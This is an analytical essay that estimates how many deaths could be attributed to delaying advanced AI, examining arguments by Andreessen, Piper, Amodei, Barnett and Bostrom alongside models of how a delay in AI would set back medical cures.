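# How many deaths can be attributed to a delay in advanced AI?

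## What does it mean to say that delaying AI costs lives?

People who want faster progress in artificial intelligence often argue that slowing it down will cost lives. They say that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the research work of human experts or better, would find cures for diseases that now kill millions of people a year. If the AI arrives later, so do the cures, and they attribute the deaths in between to the delay. Writers also call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, among other names, but the argument is the same whichever name they use. Some people who accept the argument want AI companies to speed up, while others still want them to slow down.

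### Who makes the claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the claim most bluntly in an October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end.

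Kelsey Piper, a journalist who favours slower development, set out the argument much more fully in *The Costs of Caution* (2023), a reply to a Twitter user who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill people, who cannot wait. Piper wrote that tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers work on problems such as disease and ageing, but in every field useful questions go unstudied because there are too few people. Once AI could do AI research as well as a human expert, it might soon lead to systems far better than any human at every part of medical research, from thinking up ideas and designing experiments to dealing with bureaucracies. The world would then have the equivalent of hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, more than a thousand times the present effort. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should therefore see a good chance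 of one within years of such AI. Piper's own grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI was perhaps their best hope of living more than a few years longer. Piper still wanted to go slowly, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since taken much the same position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalled his own father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he wrote the essay to call for slower improvement in AI models.

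*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, by the researcher Matthew Barnett (2026), starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low and doubts that waiting would reduce it much, but expects that "nearly a billion" people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during a decade of delay. In answer to the magazine's question about medical AI, Barnett argues that general-purpose AI agents, the kind that worry advocates of a slowdown, would do far more for health than specialised medical systems, because cures require whole supporting industries as well as research.

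In the best-known analogy, Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette, as is often done. A patient with advanced heart disease who declines a bypass operation still faces a small risk of death every day, and that risk accumulates. It may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but the patient could die in the meantime. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, and finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

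### The arithmetic

Estimates in this debate put the number of deaths worldwide at 150,000 to 170,000 a day, and the higher figure comes to about 62 million a year. Medicine could not prevent all of them. Avertable deaths are those that AI-enabled medicine would have prevented in a given year had it already been in wide use, and any figure for their share of the total is a guess. Piper thought nearly all deaths were preventable in some sense. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine could keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, fewer than 6 million people would die each year in a world of eight billion, so about nine in ten deaths would be avertable. A more cautious share of one half, chosen purely for illustration, would mean 31 million avertable deaths a year.

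The claim then rests on one multiplication:

deaths due to the delay = deaths per year × avertable share × medical setback

The medical setback is how many years later cures reach patients because of the delay. A one-year setback means 62 million × 0.5 × 1 = 31 million lives lost, and a ten-year setback means 310 million.

Advocates usually give some reason for their figures for the first two inputs, but they tend to assume without argument that the setback equals the delay. Barnett goes from delaying AI development by a decade to "a decade of delayed progress" in the next sentence, as though the two were the same. The same assumption is built into Bostrom's formal model, where death rates fall on the day of launch. This one-to-one shift may turn out to be right, but it is an empirical claim about how research, trials and factories respond when one ingredient arrives late, and the estimated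 death toll is proportional to the setback. On the illustrative numbers, a ten-year delay would lead to 124 million deaths if it set cures back by four years, and 465 million if it somehow set them back by fifteen.

Barnett's total of nearly a billion deaths may rest on unstated assumptions about this input. At 62 million a year, deaths worldwide from all causes come to 620 million over ten years. Reaching nearly a billion would require far more deaths per year than today, or a ten-year delay in AI that set cures back by about fifteen years. Barnett gives no calculation, so the figure may just be a rough estimate.

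### Two histories compared

Attributing deaths to a delay means comparing what happened with the delay to what would have happened without it, had everything independent of the delay stayed the same. That alternative history is the counterfactual, and the number of deaths in it is the baseline. The number of deaths attributed to the delay is the actual number minus the baseline.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year. Without a delay, advanced AI arrives in 2032, and a cure that prevents 80% of the deaths reaches every patient at the start of 2038. Now suppose a treaty delays advanced AI by three years, to 2035. Some of the laboratory work goes ahead anyway, so the cure reaches patients only two years later, at the start of 2040. During 2038 and 2039 the disease kills 200,000 people instead of 40,000, so the treaty results in 160,000 more deaths.

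All of those 160,000 people die in 2038 or 2039. A patient who dies in 2033, when the AI would have existed but for the treaty, would have died even without the delay, because the cure would still have been five years away. The deaths caused by a moratorium occur between the date when a cure would have arrived and the date when it does. Most people who die during the moratorium itself would have died without it. Under the one-to-one shift, the wait for the cure is extended by exactly the length of the delay, so counting deaths during the moratorium can still give the right total. But the calculation should use death rates from the later years, which may differ from today's.

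A poorly chosen baseline can inflate the count further. If we compare the world under a moratorium with one that already has AI-enabled medicine, we blame the moratorium for every avertable death from its first day onward, including those that would have occurred anyway while developers built the AI and doctors tested its cures.

### Delay in building, in release and in medical use

"Slowing AI" can mean delaying the development of more capable systems, the release of systems already built, or the medical use of released systems by hospitals, drug companies and regulators.

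The measures under discussion in late 2026 affect both the building and the release of AI. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build that model's successors; Amodei had earlier recommended 60 to 90 days. Both steps delay building. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would also delay building, by setting speed limits on AI that improves itself, although Amodei regards an outright stop as "infeasible and undesirable". A bill from American lawmakers goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils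 bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The brief pause that Bostrom favours is a similar delay, since it would come after AGI is ready but before it is deployed at scale. None of these measures slows the medical use of systems already on the market, whereas a regulator would slow it by taking two extra years to approve an AI system for choosing cancer drugs.

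These distinctions affect how far a delay sets back medicine. A company that withholds a finished system from the public can still use it for medical research or lend it to a laboratory that does such research, so the delay to cures depends on who has access. If the system hasn't been built, no one can use it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unusual because it only keeps a new model from work on its successors. Any loss to medicine from the wait itself would come from delays to later models.

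One company's timetable does not determine when advanced AI arrives, so the length of Anthropic's measures can't simply be converted into deaths. At 31 million avertable deaths a year, six weeks would mean about 3.6 million deaths and 14 days about 1.2 million, but neither figure is credible. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's point that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival gets there at about the same time, advanced AI may arrive hardly any later and so barely set medicine back.

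In the first of the two essays, Amodei hopes that coordinated slowing across the industry will gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If that delayed advanced AI by the same amount, and if the one-to-one shift held, the illustrative death toll would be 31 to 62 million. The same calculation can't give a total for a permanent ban, because the ban has no end date. Its death toll would grow every year until medicine found the same cures by other means.

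### Gross and net counts

All the totals so far are gross counts, which include only the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. A net count subtracts the deaths that earlier AI would have caused through accidents, misuse such as an engineered pandemic, or people losing control of the systems. Fortune's objection to Andreessen, that AI might also end lives, concerns the net count. Piper and Amodei can grant that the gross count is large and still want to wait, because they expect that earlier AI would cause even more deaths than it prevented.

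Two of Barnett's cases show how far the counts can diverge. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point reduction prevents 800 million expected deaths (the number of people multiplied by the change in probability), and a one-point reduction prevents 80 million. The comparison below uses the illustrative numbers and the one-to-one shift.

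| | One-year delay, risk falls by 10 points | Ten-year delay, risk falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gross count: deaths that earlier AI would have prevented | 31 million | 310 million |
| Expected deaths that the delay prevents | 800 million | 80 million |
| Net effect of the delay | 769 million fewer deaths | 230 million more deaths |

The calculations support Barnett's verdict in both cases. Each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If AI were equally dangerous whenever it came, waiting would only postpone deaths from extinction.

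Such a tally treats all deaths alike. Bostrom instead counts expected years of life, since a person saved by rejuvenation medicine might live for centuries. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's whole frame because it leaves out future generations and ignores consent. He holds that, at the very least, a solid majority of the world's population ought to agree before anyone takes such a gamble on its behalf. These are reasons to weigh the deaths differently, or to refuse the gamble whatever the totals, but they don't change the gross count. That count depends on how much later a cure arrives because of a delay in AI, and how many people die in the meantime.

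## When does an N-year delay in AI set cures back by exactly N years?

An N-year delay in AI sets cures back by exactly N years if everything that would have happened in medicine after advanced AI arrived still happens, exactly N years later. On a graph of deaths per year, the whole curve shifts N years to the right. Multiplying avertable deaths per year by N then gives the right total, however slowly the cures reach patients. But the curve shifts this way only under several conditions, and a delay that affects only AI may well violate one of them.

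### Sliding the whole curve

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a short burst of progress that puts the world a year ahead of where it would have been in science, technology, the economy, culture and moral norms. He expects the lead to last after the burst ends, so the whole curve of quality of life over time moves one year to the left. A delay in everything would move the curve to the right in the same way.

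Ord gets this result because he moves "the entire internal clock of civilisation". He warns that if only some fields got ahead, the others would probably hold back their further progress. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a book chapter that gives the mathematics, he also guesses that bringing all progress forward by a year might take about as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year.

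A delay in AI alone holds back much less. A treaty that delays AI by three years doesn't delay cell biology, hospital construction or the collection of patient records. Ord's warning therefore applies in reverse, because the fields that kept going help medicine advance. If advanced AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2032, it will have three more years of laboratory results to learn from, and may need less time to turn them into cures.

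If every field stopped for N years and then carried on as before, cures would come exactly N years late. If only AI is delayed, and progress in other fields never makes cures harder to find, cures come at most N years late. They might come on time if something other than AI was holding them up. A delay in AI could set cures back by more than N years only if it also held up something else, for instance by driving investors out of biotechnology or by restricting the computers that biologists use.

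Ord also distinguishes a shift from a slow-down, in which progress is permanently slower. If all progress were 10% slower from now on, a cure due in nine years would come one year late and a cure due in 45 years would come five years late, so no single N would describe the setback. The speed limits that Amodei proposes would slow AI in this way while they lasted. If they ended, and AI then improved as fast as it would have from the same starting point without them, the result would be a shift of fixed length.

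Permanent changes in the speed of progress may be rare. Ord points out that whoever makes an inevitable breakthrough early only brings it forward. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world. If advanced AI is equally hard to avoid, a moratorium changes when it arrives, so a shift is a reasonable first description of the effect on AI itself.

### How many deaths the shift adds

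Call the number of deaths per year before AI *a*, and the number once AI-enabled medicine has fully spread *b*. In the illustrative numbers, *a* is 62 million and *b* is 31 million. Deaths may fall from *a* to *b* overnight, gradually, in jumps, or after ten years in which nothing changes. If a delay slides that path N years later, then whatever its shape,

extra deaths = N × (a − b)

We can see why by breaking the fall into 31 steps, each of which lowers deaths by a million a year. The delay makes each step come N years later, and a million more people die in each of those years. Each step therefore adds N million deaths, and all 31 add 31 × N million. The total doesn't depend on when the steps come, because each is delayed by the same amount. Even a temporary rise in deaths along the way would leave the total unchanged, since the delay would postpone both the rise and the recovery from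 it.

The algebra is just as short. Write D(t) for deaths per year at time t without the delay, and D(t − N) for deaths with it. Add up both from the date when AI would have arrived to some later date by which both have settled at *b*:

total with the delay − total without it = N × a − N × b

The delayed world spends N more years at the old death rate before the rate starts to fall, and N fewer years at the new rate before the count stops. Deaths during the fall are the same in both worlds, so they cancel out.

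Ord proves a more general version, in which the curve represents the value of humanity's whole future. Moving the curve left by a short time δt removes a slice at the beginning, about as high as the present level v₀, and adds a slice at the end, about as high as the final level v_τ. The gain is therefore about (v_τ − v₀)δt, whatever the curve's shape in between. The formula is approximate because the curve may slope within a slice, but if it changes by less than 5% a year, the estimated area of each slice is accurate to within 5% for shifts of up to a year. With deaths constant at both ends, the slices are rectangles and the formula is exact. For a delay, Ord makes δt negative and fills the gap with a flat line at the present level, which here means N more years at *a*.

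With the illustrative numbers, a two-year delay causes 2 × (62 − 31) = 62 million additional deaths. The table shows when those people die if cures reach everyone at once, and if cures spread evenly over twenty years, so that annual deaths fall by a further 1.55 million each year.

| Year after AI would have arrived | Extra deaths if cures spread overnight | Extra deaths if cures spread over twenty years |
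|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 million | 1.55 million |
| 2 | 31 million | 3.1 million |
| 3 to 20 | none | 3.1 million a year, or 55.8 million in all |
| 21 | none | 1.55 million |
| Total | 62 million | 62 million |

A two-year delay in AI means every patient gets a cure two years later, even if the cure takes twenty years to reach everyone. If cures spread slowly, more than nine in ten of the extra deaths come after the AI has arrived. A fixed wait for clinical trials doesn't reduce the total either. If every cure needed ten years of trials and then reached everyone at once, 31 million more people would die in each of years 11 and 12, and the total would again be 62 million.

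The count of deaths has to stop on the same calendar date in both worlds. If we instead followed each world until its cures had fully spread, we would count two more years in the delayed world and attribute all 62 million deaths in each of those years to the delay. The total would be 124 million, twice the correct figure, because half of those people would have died even with the cures.

Where the count ends matters even more for Ord's question of whether progress makes humanity's whole future better. If humanity ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, Ord finds that advancing everything by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which could be much higher. If progress also brings the end a year closer, the world just loses a year at today's quality. In that case, a one-year delay would add a year to human history. The possibility that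 the end date moves affects the net count but not the gross count, which can stop as soon as deaths have settled at *b* in both worlds.

### What has to be true

The formula gives the right answer only if annual deaths would have stayed constant without AI, nothing but AI would have led to the cures, only the lack of AI was holding them up, the lost time is never made up, and AI does lead to the cures.

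Assuming constant annual deaths is a fair approximation for a year or two. Our World in Data gives 63 million deaths for 2025, close to the 62 million used here. Over decades, population growth and ageing will raise the number, while ordinary medical progress will lower it. When annual deaths change, the effect of a delay depends on how fast cures spread. Suppose AI-enabled medicine would halve deaths whenever it came, but deaths without it rose by 1% a year. A two-year delay would then cause about 63 million extra deaths if cures spread overnight and about 69 million if they took twenty years, because slow spread moves the extra deaths into years when more people are dying. If deaths without AI were falling, slow spread would make the total smaller.

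A delay in AI can set a cure back only until researchers find it without advanced AI. If they would have found a treatment three years after AI would have, patients wait three extra years whether AI is delayed by three years or thirty. A delay of less than three years may still set the treatment back by the full length of the delay.

AI also has to be the limiting step, meaning the one that determines when the cure arrives. Suppose advanced AI needs two years to design a vaccine, and the only factory that could make it opens in 2037. If the AI arrives in 2032, the design is ready in 2034 but can't be used until 2037. If the AI arrives in 2035, the design is ready just as the factory opens, so the three-year delay doesn't set the vaccine back at all. A longer delay would set it back, but by three years less than the full delay.

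The shift must also be permanent. If it is temporary, slow spread does reduce the deaths from the delay. Ord's formula for a temporary shift replaces the final level v_τ with the level on the date when the curve rejoins its original path. Suppose there is a two-year delay, cures spread over twenty years, and the world catches up with its original schedule by the tenth year. By then, annual deaths would have fallen by 15.5 million, so the delay causes about 2 × 15.5 million = 31 million deaths instead of 62 million. If cures had spread overnight, all 62 million people would have died by the end of the second year, and catching up later could save none of them.

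Finally, the formula takes for granted that advanced AI will produce the cures. If we give that a probability p, and p is the same with or without the delay, the expected number of extra deaths is

p × N × (a − b)

At p = 0.6, a two-year delay causes an expected 37 million deaths. This is a weighted average of two possible outcomes, 62 million deaths and zero, and nobody would know which was true until long after the decision. We can treat uncertainty about how much AI would achieve in the same way. Suppose it has a 50% chance of halving deaths, a 30% chance of cutting them by a tenth and a 20% chance of doing nothing. The average reduction is 17.4 million deaths a year, so a two-year delay would cause about 35 million expected deaths.

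Uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't affect the total if annual deaths without AI stay constant, because the arrival date doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who thinks AI could arrive in 2030 or 2050 should give the same total as someone who is sure of 2035. But if waiting makes AI more likely to turn out well, p changes during the delay, and multiplying by a single probability leaves out this benefit, which Bostrom's model includes.

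### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom calculates how long a person alive today could expect to live, depending on when superintelligence is launched. He assumes that everyone faces a constant risk of death of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 a year after a successful one. When the yearly risk is constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so these figures mean 40 and 1,400 more years of life. The 40 comes from subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year.

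In the simplest version, the only choice is between launching AI now and never launching it. If AI's medical advances would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching gives people more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years for certain. If those advances raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

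The fuller version lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety work reduces that risk at a continuous rate r, so a launch after t years has a risk of p₀e^(−rt). The expected number of remaining years is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The part after it is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

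The one-to-one shift enters through t, because the risk of death drops on the launch date and nothing that happens earlier can bring the drop any closer. If we add N years to t, everyone spends another N years at the old risk. With no danger of catastrophe at all, launching today gives 1,400 expected years and launching in a year gives 1,366. The average person loses 34 years because about one person in forty dies during the wait and misses the chance of a very long life. (In a world of eight billion, a risk of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, which matters most for short delays.)

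Bostrom finds the best launch date by working out when another moment of waiting would stop adding to E(t):

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

If the part inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The difference m₀ − m₁ has the same role as *a* − *b* in the death count: the more AI would lower the risk of death, the more harm each year of waiting does and the earlier the best launch date. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI each year, the best choice is to launch immediately when the initial risk is below about 19%, wait eight months when it is 20%, and wait 9.4 years when it is 50%.

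Bostrom says that the single launch date is a simplification. He writes that superintelligence may arrive gradually, as systems improve, companies deploy them and the economy absorbs them, with no particular moment of launch. He uses one date because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects his points to carry over to more complicated cases. He also lists constant mortality before the launch among the assumptions that may fail, and later considers versions in which mortality falls or rises.

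The model's sudden drop in death rates conflicts somewhat with what Bostrom says about medicine elsewhere in the paper. He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. Treatments invented by superintelligence might also need trials and factories, but the model includes no wait for them after the launch.

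Adding a lag between the launch and the cures makes little difference to the best launch date. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, safety work again removes a tenth of the risk each year, and the cures all arrive twenty years after launch. The best delay rises from 9.4 years to 9.5. People still lose a full year of cures for every year of delay.

The recommendation is much more sensitive to the assumption that each year of delay sets the cures back by a full year. Suppose the twenty-year wait stays the same, but other medical research continues during the delay, so that each year's delay in launching AI sets the cures back by only six months. Waiting then does about half as much harm and still makes the launch safer by the same amount, so the best delay rises to about 15 years.

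## How far would medicine advance in the meantime without advanced AI?

If a treaty holds back advanced AI for five years, human researchers can still look for cures during that time. They may find some before AI would have, and may also learn things that leave AI with less to do once it arrives. How much this shortens the setback to medicine depends on whether AI can build on human work, and on how much faster AI would have done the same work.

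### A race to the cure

The simplest model assumes that humans and AI work separately on the same cure, which reaches patients as soon as either finishes. Suppose humans would finish in year H, while AI would arrive in year A and need another L years. The cure then comes in year H or year A + L, whichever is earlier. Delaying AI by N years moves its finish to year A + N + L and does not change H. If AI would still finish first, the cure comes N years later, and human research in the meantime does not bring it any sooner.

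Readers discussing Piper's essay considered a case like this. Humans alone would cure cancer in 2200, but AGI built in 2035 would bring the cure forward to 2040. A ten-year delay moves the cure to 2050, when the human team is still 150 years from finishing, so the setback is the full ten years. Human research would make a difference only if the delay lasted more than 160 years. In general,

setback = N or (H − A − L), whichever is smaller

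where H − A − L is AI's lead over the human team.

Nobody knows when humans would find the cure without advanced AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a lucky discovery gives them the cure in 2042, which would cut the setback from a ten-year AI delay to two years, and that otherwise they need until 2200. The expected setback is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 years, only 0.4 years less than if there were no chance of an early discovery.

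### Human work that carries over

The race model leaves out the head start that human research during the delay would give AI. The accumulation model includes it by treating a cure as a fixed amount of work that humans begin and AI completes.

Suppose the cure needs R years of research at the human pace, and AI works *k* times as fast, where *k* is the research multiplier. Humans do A years of the work before AI arrives, and AI does the remaining R − A in (R − A)/k years:

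cure date without the delay = A + (R − A)/k

With a delay, humans have N more years, so AI has less left to do:

cure date with the delay = A + N + (R − A − N)/k

Subtracting one from the other gives

setback = N − N/k = N(1 − 1/k)

Patients wait N years longer for AI, but the work that humans do in those years saves AI N/k years of its own. (This takes the pace during the delay to be that of humans with no AI at all. AI tools already in use would make it faster.)

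For example, a cure might need 60 years of human research, with AI due in year 10 but delayed by five years. If AI does the research 10 times as fast (*k* = 10), then without the delay it would do the remaining 50 years of work in five and finish at year 15. With the delay, it starts at year 15 with 45 years of work left and finishes at year 19.5, a setback of 4.5 years. The table also shows how many deaths the delay would cause if all AI-enabled cures followed this pattern and could together avert 31 million deaths a year.

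| Research multiplier (k) | Years until the cure, without the delay | Years until the cure, with the delay | Setback | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 37.5 | 2.5 years | 78 million |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 4 years | 124 million |
| 10 | 15 | 19.5 | 4.5 years | 140 million |
| 100 | 10.5 | 15.45 | 4.95 years | 153 million |

The one-to-one shift, in which medicine is set back by the full length of the delay, would give 155 million deaths. The actual setback depends on *k*, the factor by which AI speeds up medical research. If *k* is 1, AI doesn't speed up research, and delaying it causes no setback. If *k* is at least 2, the setback is at least half the delay. Raising *k* from 10 to 1,000 adds less than six months to the setback in this example. People who expect very different speedups may therefore give similar estimates of the deaths caused by a delay, provided they all think *k*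 is at least 2.

The two models give almost the same answer in the cancer example. AI that finishes by 2040 would do 165 years of human research in five years, so *k* is 33, and a ten-year delay sets the cure back by 9.7 years instead of ten. The choice of model matters much more when AI is only a few times faster than people.

Some human work will not be useful to AI. For example, researchers might spend the delay improving a drug for a disease that AI would cure with a vaccine. If only a share *c* of their work is useful, the setback is N(1 − c/k). If *k* is 2 and half the work is useful, a five-year delay sets the cure back by 3.75 years. If *c* is zero, the setback is the full N years, as in the race model.

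AI may also get faster after it arrives. Human work during the delay leaves AI with less to do at the end, so the relevant *k* is the one AI has reached when it finishes the cure. If AI works at twice the human pace for its first five years and twenty times the human pace after that, the cure in the table comes in 17 years without the delay and 21.75 years with it. The setback is 4.75 years, the same as if *k* had been 20 from the start.

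### When humans would finish first

The formula N(1 − 1/k) applies only if AI arrives before humans finish. If the delay lasts longer than that, the cure comes in year R however late AI is, so the full formula is

setback = (1 − 1/k) × N or (1 − 1/k) × (R − A), whichever is smaller

A delay in AI can set back the 60-year cure by at most 45 years if *k* is 10, or 25 years if *k* is 2. A five-year delay is too short to reach either limit. But if a cure needs only 12 years of human research, AI due in year 10 could save at most two years. With *k* at 10, AI would complete the cure about ten weeks after arriving. If AI comes five years late, humans finish first, in year 12, and patients wait 1.8 years longer.

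Most of the harm from a delay therefore comes from diseases that human researchers are far from curing.

### How much faster would AI make research?

Piper imagined more than a thousand times as much effort going into medical research. If that made research a thousand times faster, human work during a five-year delay would bring the cure forward by less than two days. But adding researchers doesn't necessarily shorten experiments by the same factor.

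*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* gives a reason to expect a much smaller multiplier. Researchers testing a treatment for ageing have to wait many years to see how it affects people with different ways of life and different side effects, whereas developers of AI that makes pictures or text could look at the output and improve their models very quickly. If this waiting takes up two-fifths of research time and AI can't shorten it, *k* can't exceed 2.5, even if AI does everything else instantly. A five-year delay would then set the cure back by at most three years, provided human researchers used the time to start the long studies that AI would otherwise have had to wait for.

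Some of the preparation for a cure happens outside medicine. Barnett points out that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, which needed other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. But industries grow without AI too, and any plants they build during a delay will still be there when it ends. This favours the accumulation model over the race.

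### A year without science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates how far health would fall behind if all science stopped for a year and then resumed. Clancy wrote it as a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to find out whether faster science is worth the risk that it will help someone engineer a pandemic. His figures suggest how much medical progress depends on new research and how long that research takes to reach patients. He models science and not AI, so the figures don't measure the effect of a delay in AI.

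Clancy attributes 56.25% of gains in life expectancy to science. He starts by assuming that half the gains come directly from science and half from economic growth. The studies he cites attribute 68–80% of the fall in deaths among children under five to "technical progress", but that category includes everything not explained by income, women's education and the number of doctors. Some of the growth also depends on science. Clancy estimates that a year's pause in science would eventually cut growth by 0.25 percentage points for one year, an eighth of the usual 2% in rich countries. An eighth of the half that comes from growth is 6.25%, which brings the total to 56.25%.

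Clancy reaches the 0.25 points by dividing up the value of new technology. Inventions whose patents cite scientific papers directly account for about 30% of it, and he assumes that they would lose half their value in a year without science. Another 50% depends on science indirectly and would lose a fifth. The total loss would be 15% + 10% = 25% of technological progress. Clancy puts the contribution of technological progress at one percentage point of growth a year, so the loss is 0.25 points. He says he chose the figure of one half "a bit arbitrarily".

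Clancy assumes that a discovery's effects arrive after 74 years. Evidence from research budgets and from the papers that patents cite suggests that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a useful technology in a leading economy. To estimate how long technology then takes to spread, he looks up when rich countries reached today's world averages. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019, a level the United States had reached in 1976. Such comparisons give an average lag of about 48 years for health and 60 years for income. He adds the midpoint, 54 years, to the first 20 to get 74. For deaths alone, the health figure seems the better choice, and would make the total 68 years.

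The world's death rate fell from about 10 per thousand people in 1985 to 7.5 in 2019, or by about 0.075 per thousand each year. Clancy projects this decline forward as a straight line. In this projection, a pause in science slows the decline for one year, after which it returns to its previous rate. The decline never speeds up to compensate, so mortality stays permanently higher than it would have been without the pause.

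Clancy's text and equation give different figures for how much the pause slows the fall in the death rate. If science accounts for 56.25% of the fall, the pause removes 0.5625 × 0.000075 = 0.000042 and leaves 0.000033. The text correctly gives the remaining fall as about 0.000033, but the equation uses 0.000042, which is the part that is lost. Because of the same mistake, Clancy gives population growth after the pause as 0.5967% a year when it should be 0.5958%. In a world of eight billion people, the correct loss means about 340,000 more deaths a year, whereas the equation implies about 260,000.

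The gap can't last forever, since a straight line falling at this rate would reach zero deaths in about a century. Clancy builds another version of the model in which life expectancy rises ever more slowly, and people eventually all live to 120. In this version, a one-year pause sets health back by about seven months (56.25% of a year), but those months matter less and less as progress slows. The health benefit of a year of science falls by more than 80%, partly because this version also leaves out the children people would have had if they had lived longer.

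In Clancy's model, health improves during the pause at 43.75% of its usual pace, so the usual pace is about 2.3 times as fast. With *k* at 2.3, the accumulation formula N(1 − 1/k) gives a setback of about 0.56 years for each year of delay, which matches the seven-month setback. Advanced AI could have a much larger multiplier than ordinary science does, and each year of delay would then cause a larger setback.

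The long lags in Clancy's model also mean that much of the medical progress of the next few decades will come from discoveries scientists have already made. That progress should continue whether or not AI is delayed. The model offers little information about a world with advanced AI, though. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that past trends will stop applying, mainly because AI might transform society, which leaves only a 22% chance that they still apply after 74 years.

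### How fast is health improving now?

Progress without advanced AI has been rapid by historical standards. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), using United Nations estimates, puts world life expectancy at 73.8 years in 2026, up from 46.4 in 1950. The average gain was more than four months per year.

The gains aren't guaranteed. Global life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2023, just below the 73.4 of 2019, according to World Health Organization estimates reported in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). If it had kept rising at its earlier pace, it would have gained over a year in that time. The number of years people can expect to live in good health was also still 0.4 below its 2019 level.

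Death rates are a better way to compare this with what AI might do. After adjusting for age, the world's death rate fell by about two-thirds between 1950 and 2023, or roughly 1.5% a year. (The number of deaths still rose, because the population grew and aged.) At that pace, halving the death rate, as AI-enabled medicine does in the illustrative numbers, would take about 46 years. Five years of background progress would lower it by about 7%, and ten years by about 14%.

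In the accumulation model, these figures mean that death rates would halve in 4.6 years instead of 46 if advanced AI made health improve ten times as fast. After a five-year delay, 41 years' worth of progress would remain, which would take 4.1 years with AI. Death rates would therefore halve 4.5 years later than without the delay, the same setback as before. This comparison is rough because some of the past fall in death rates came from rising incomes and better sanitation, which AI might not speed up as much as it speeds up research.

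Humans may also find new cures more slowly than past progress suggests. Much of the world's progress has come from poorer countries adopting treatments and public health measures that rich countries already had. If world life expectancy is where America's was in the 1970s, it can keep rising for decades without new discoveries. In rich countries, progress depends more on new medicine and has slowed.

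In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* that life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. Their data covered eight of these countries, Hong Kong and the United States up to 2019. They expect that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100, and they call radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself. Bostrom and others hope AI will slow ageing in this way. The trend shows that existing kinds of medicine are bringing smaller gains, but not whether a different kind would work.

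If Olshansky and colleagues are right, human researchers are very far from achieving what advocates expect from AI and would be unlikely to get there during a delay of five or ten years. The setback would then depend mainly on how much of the researchers' work AI could use and how large *k* is.

### If death rates fell before AI arrived

Bostrom considers how the best launch date would change if another breakthrough, "especially effective anti-aging therapies", lowered death rates first. Such a breakthrough could come from medical research without AI or from AI less capable than AGI. People would then have less to lose by waiting, so safety work could continue for longer.

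People could change their plans before the breakthrough arrived. In Bostrom's example, we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer. The risk of dying during those 50 years would be about the same as over 9.5 years today, because five years at the present risk would be followed by 45 years at a tenth of it, equivalent to another 4.5 years.

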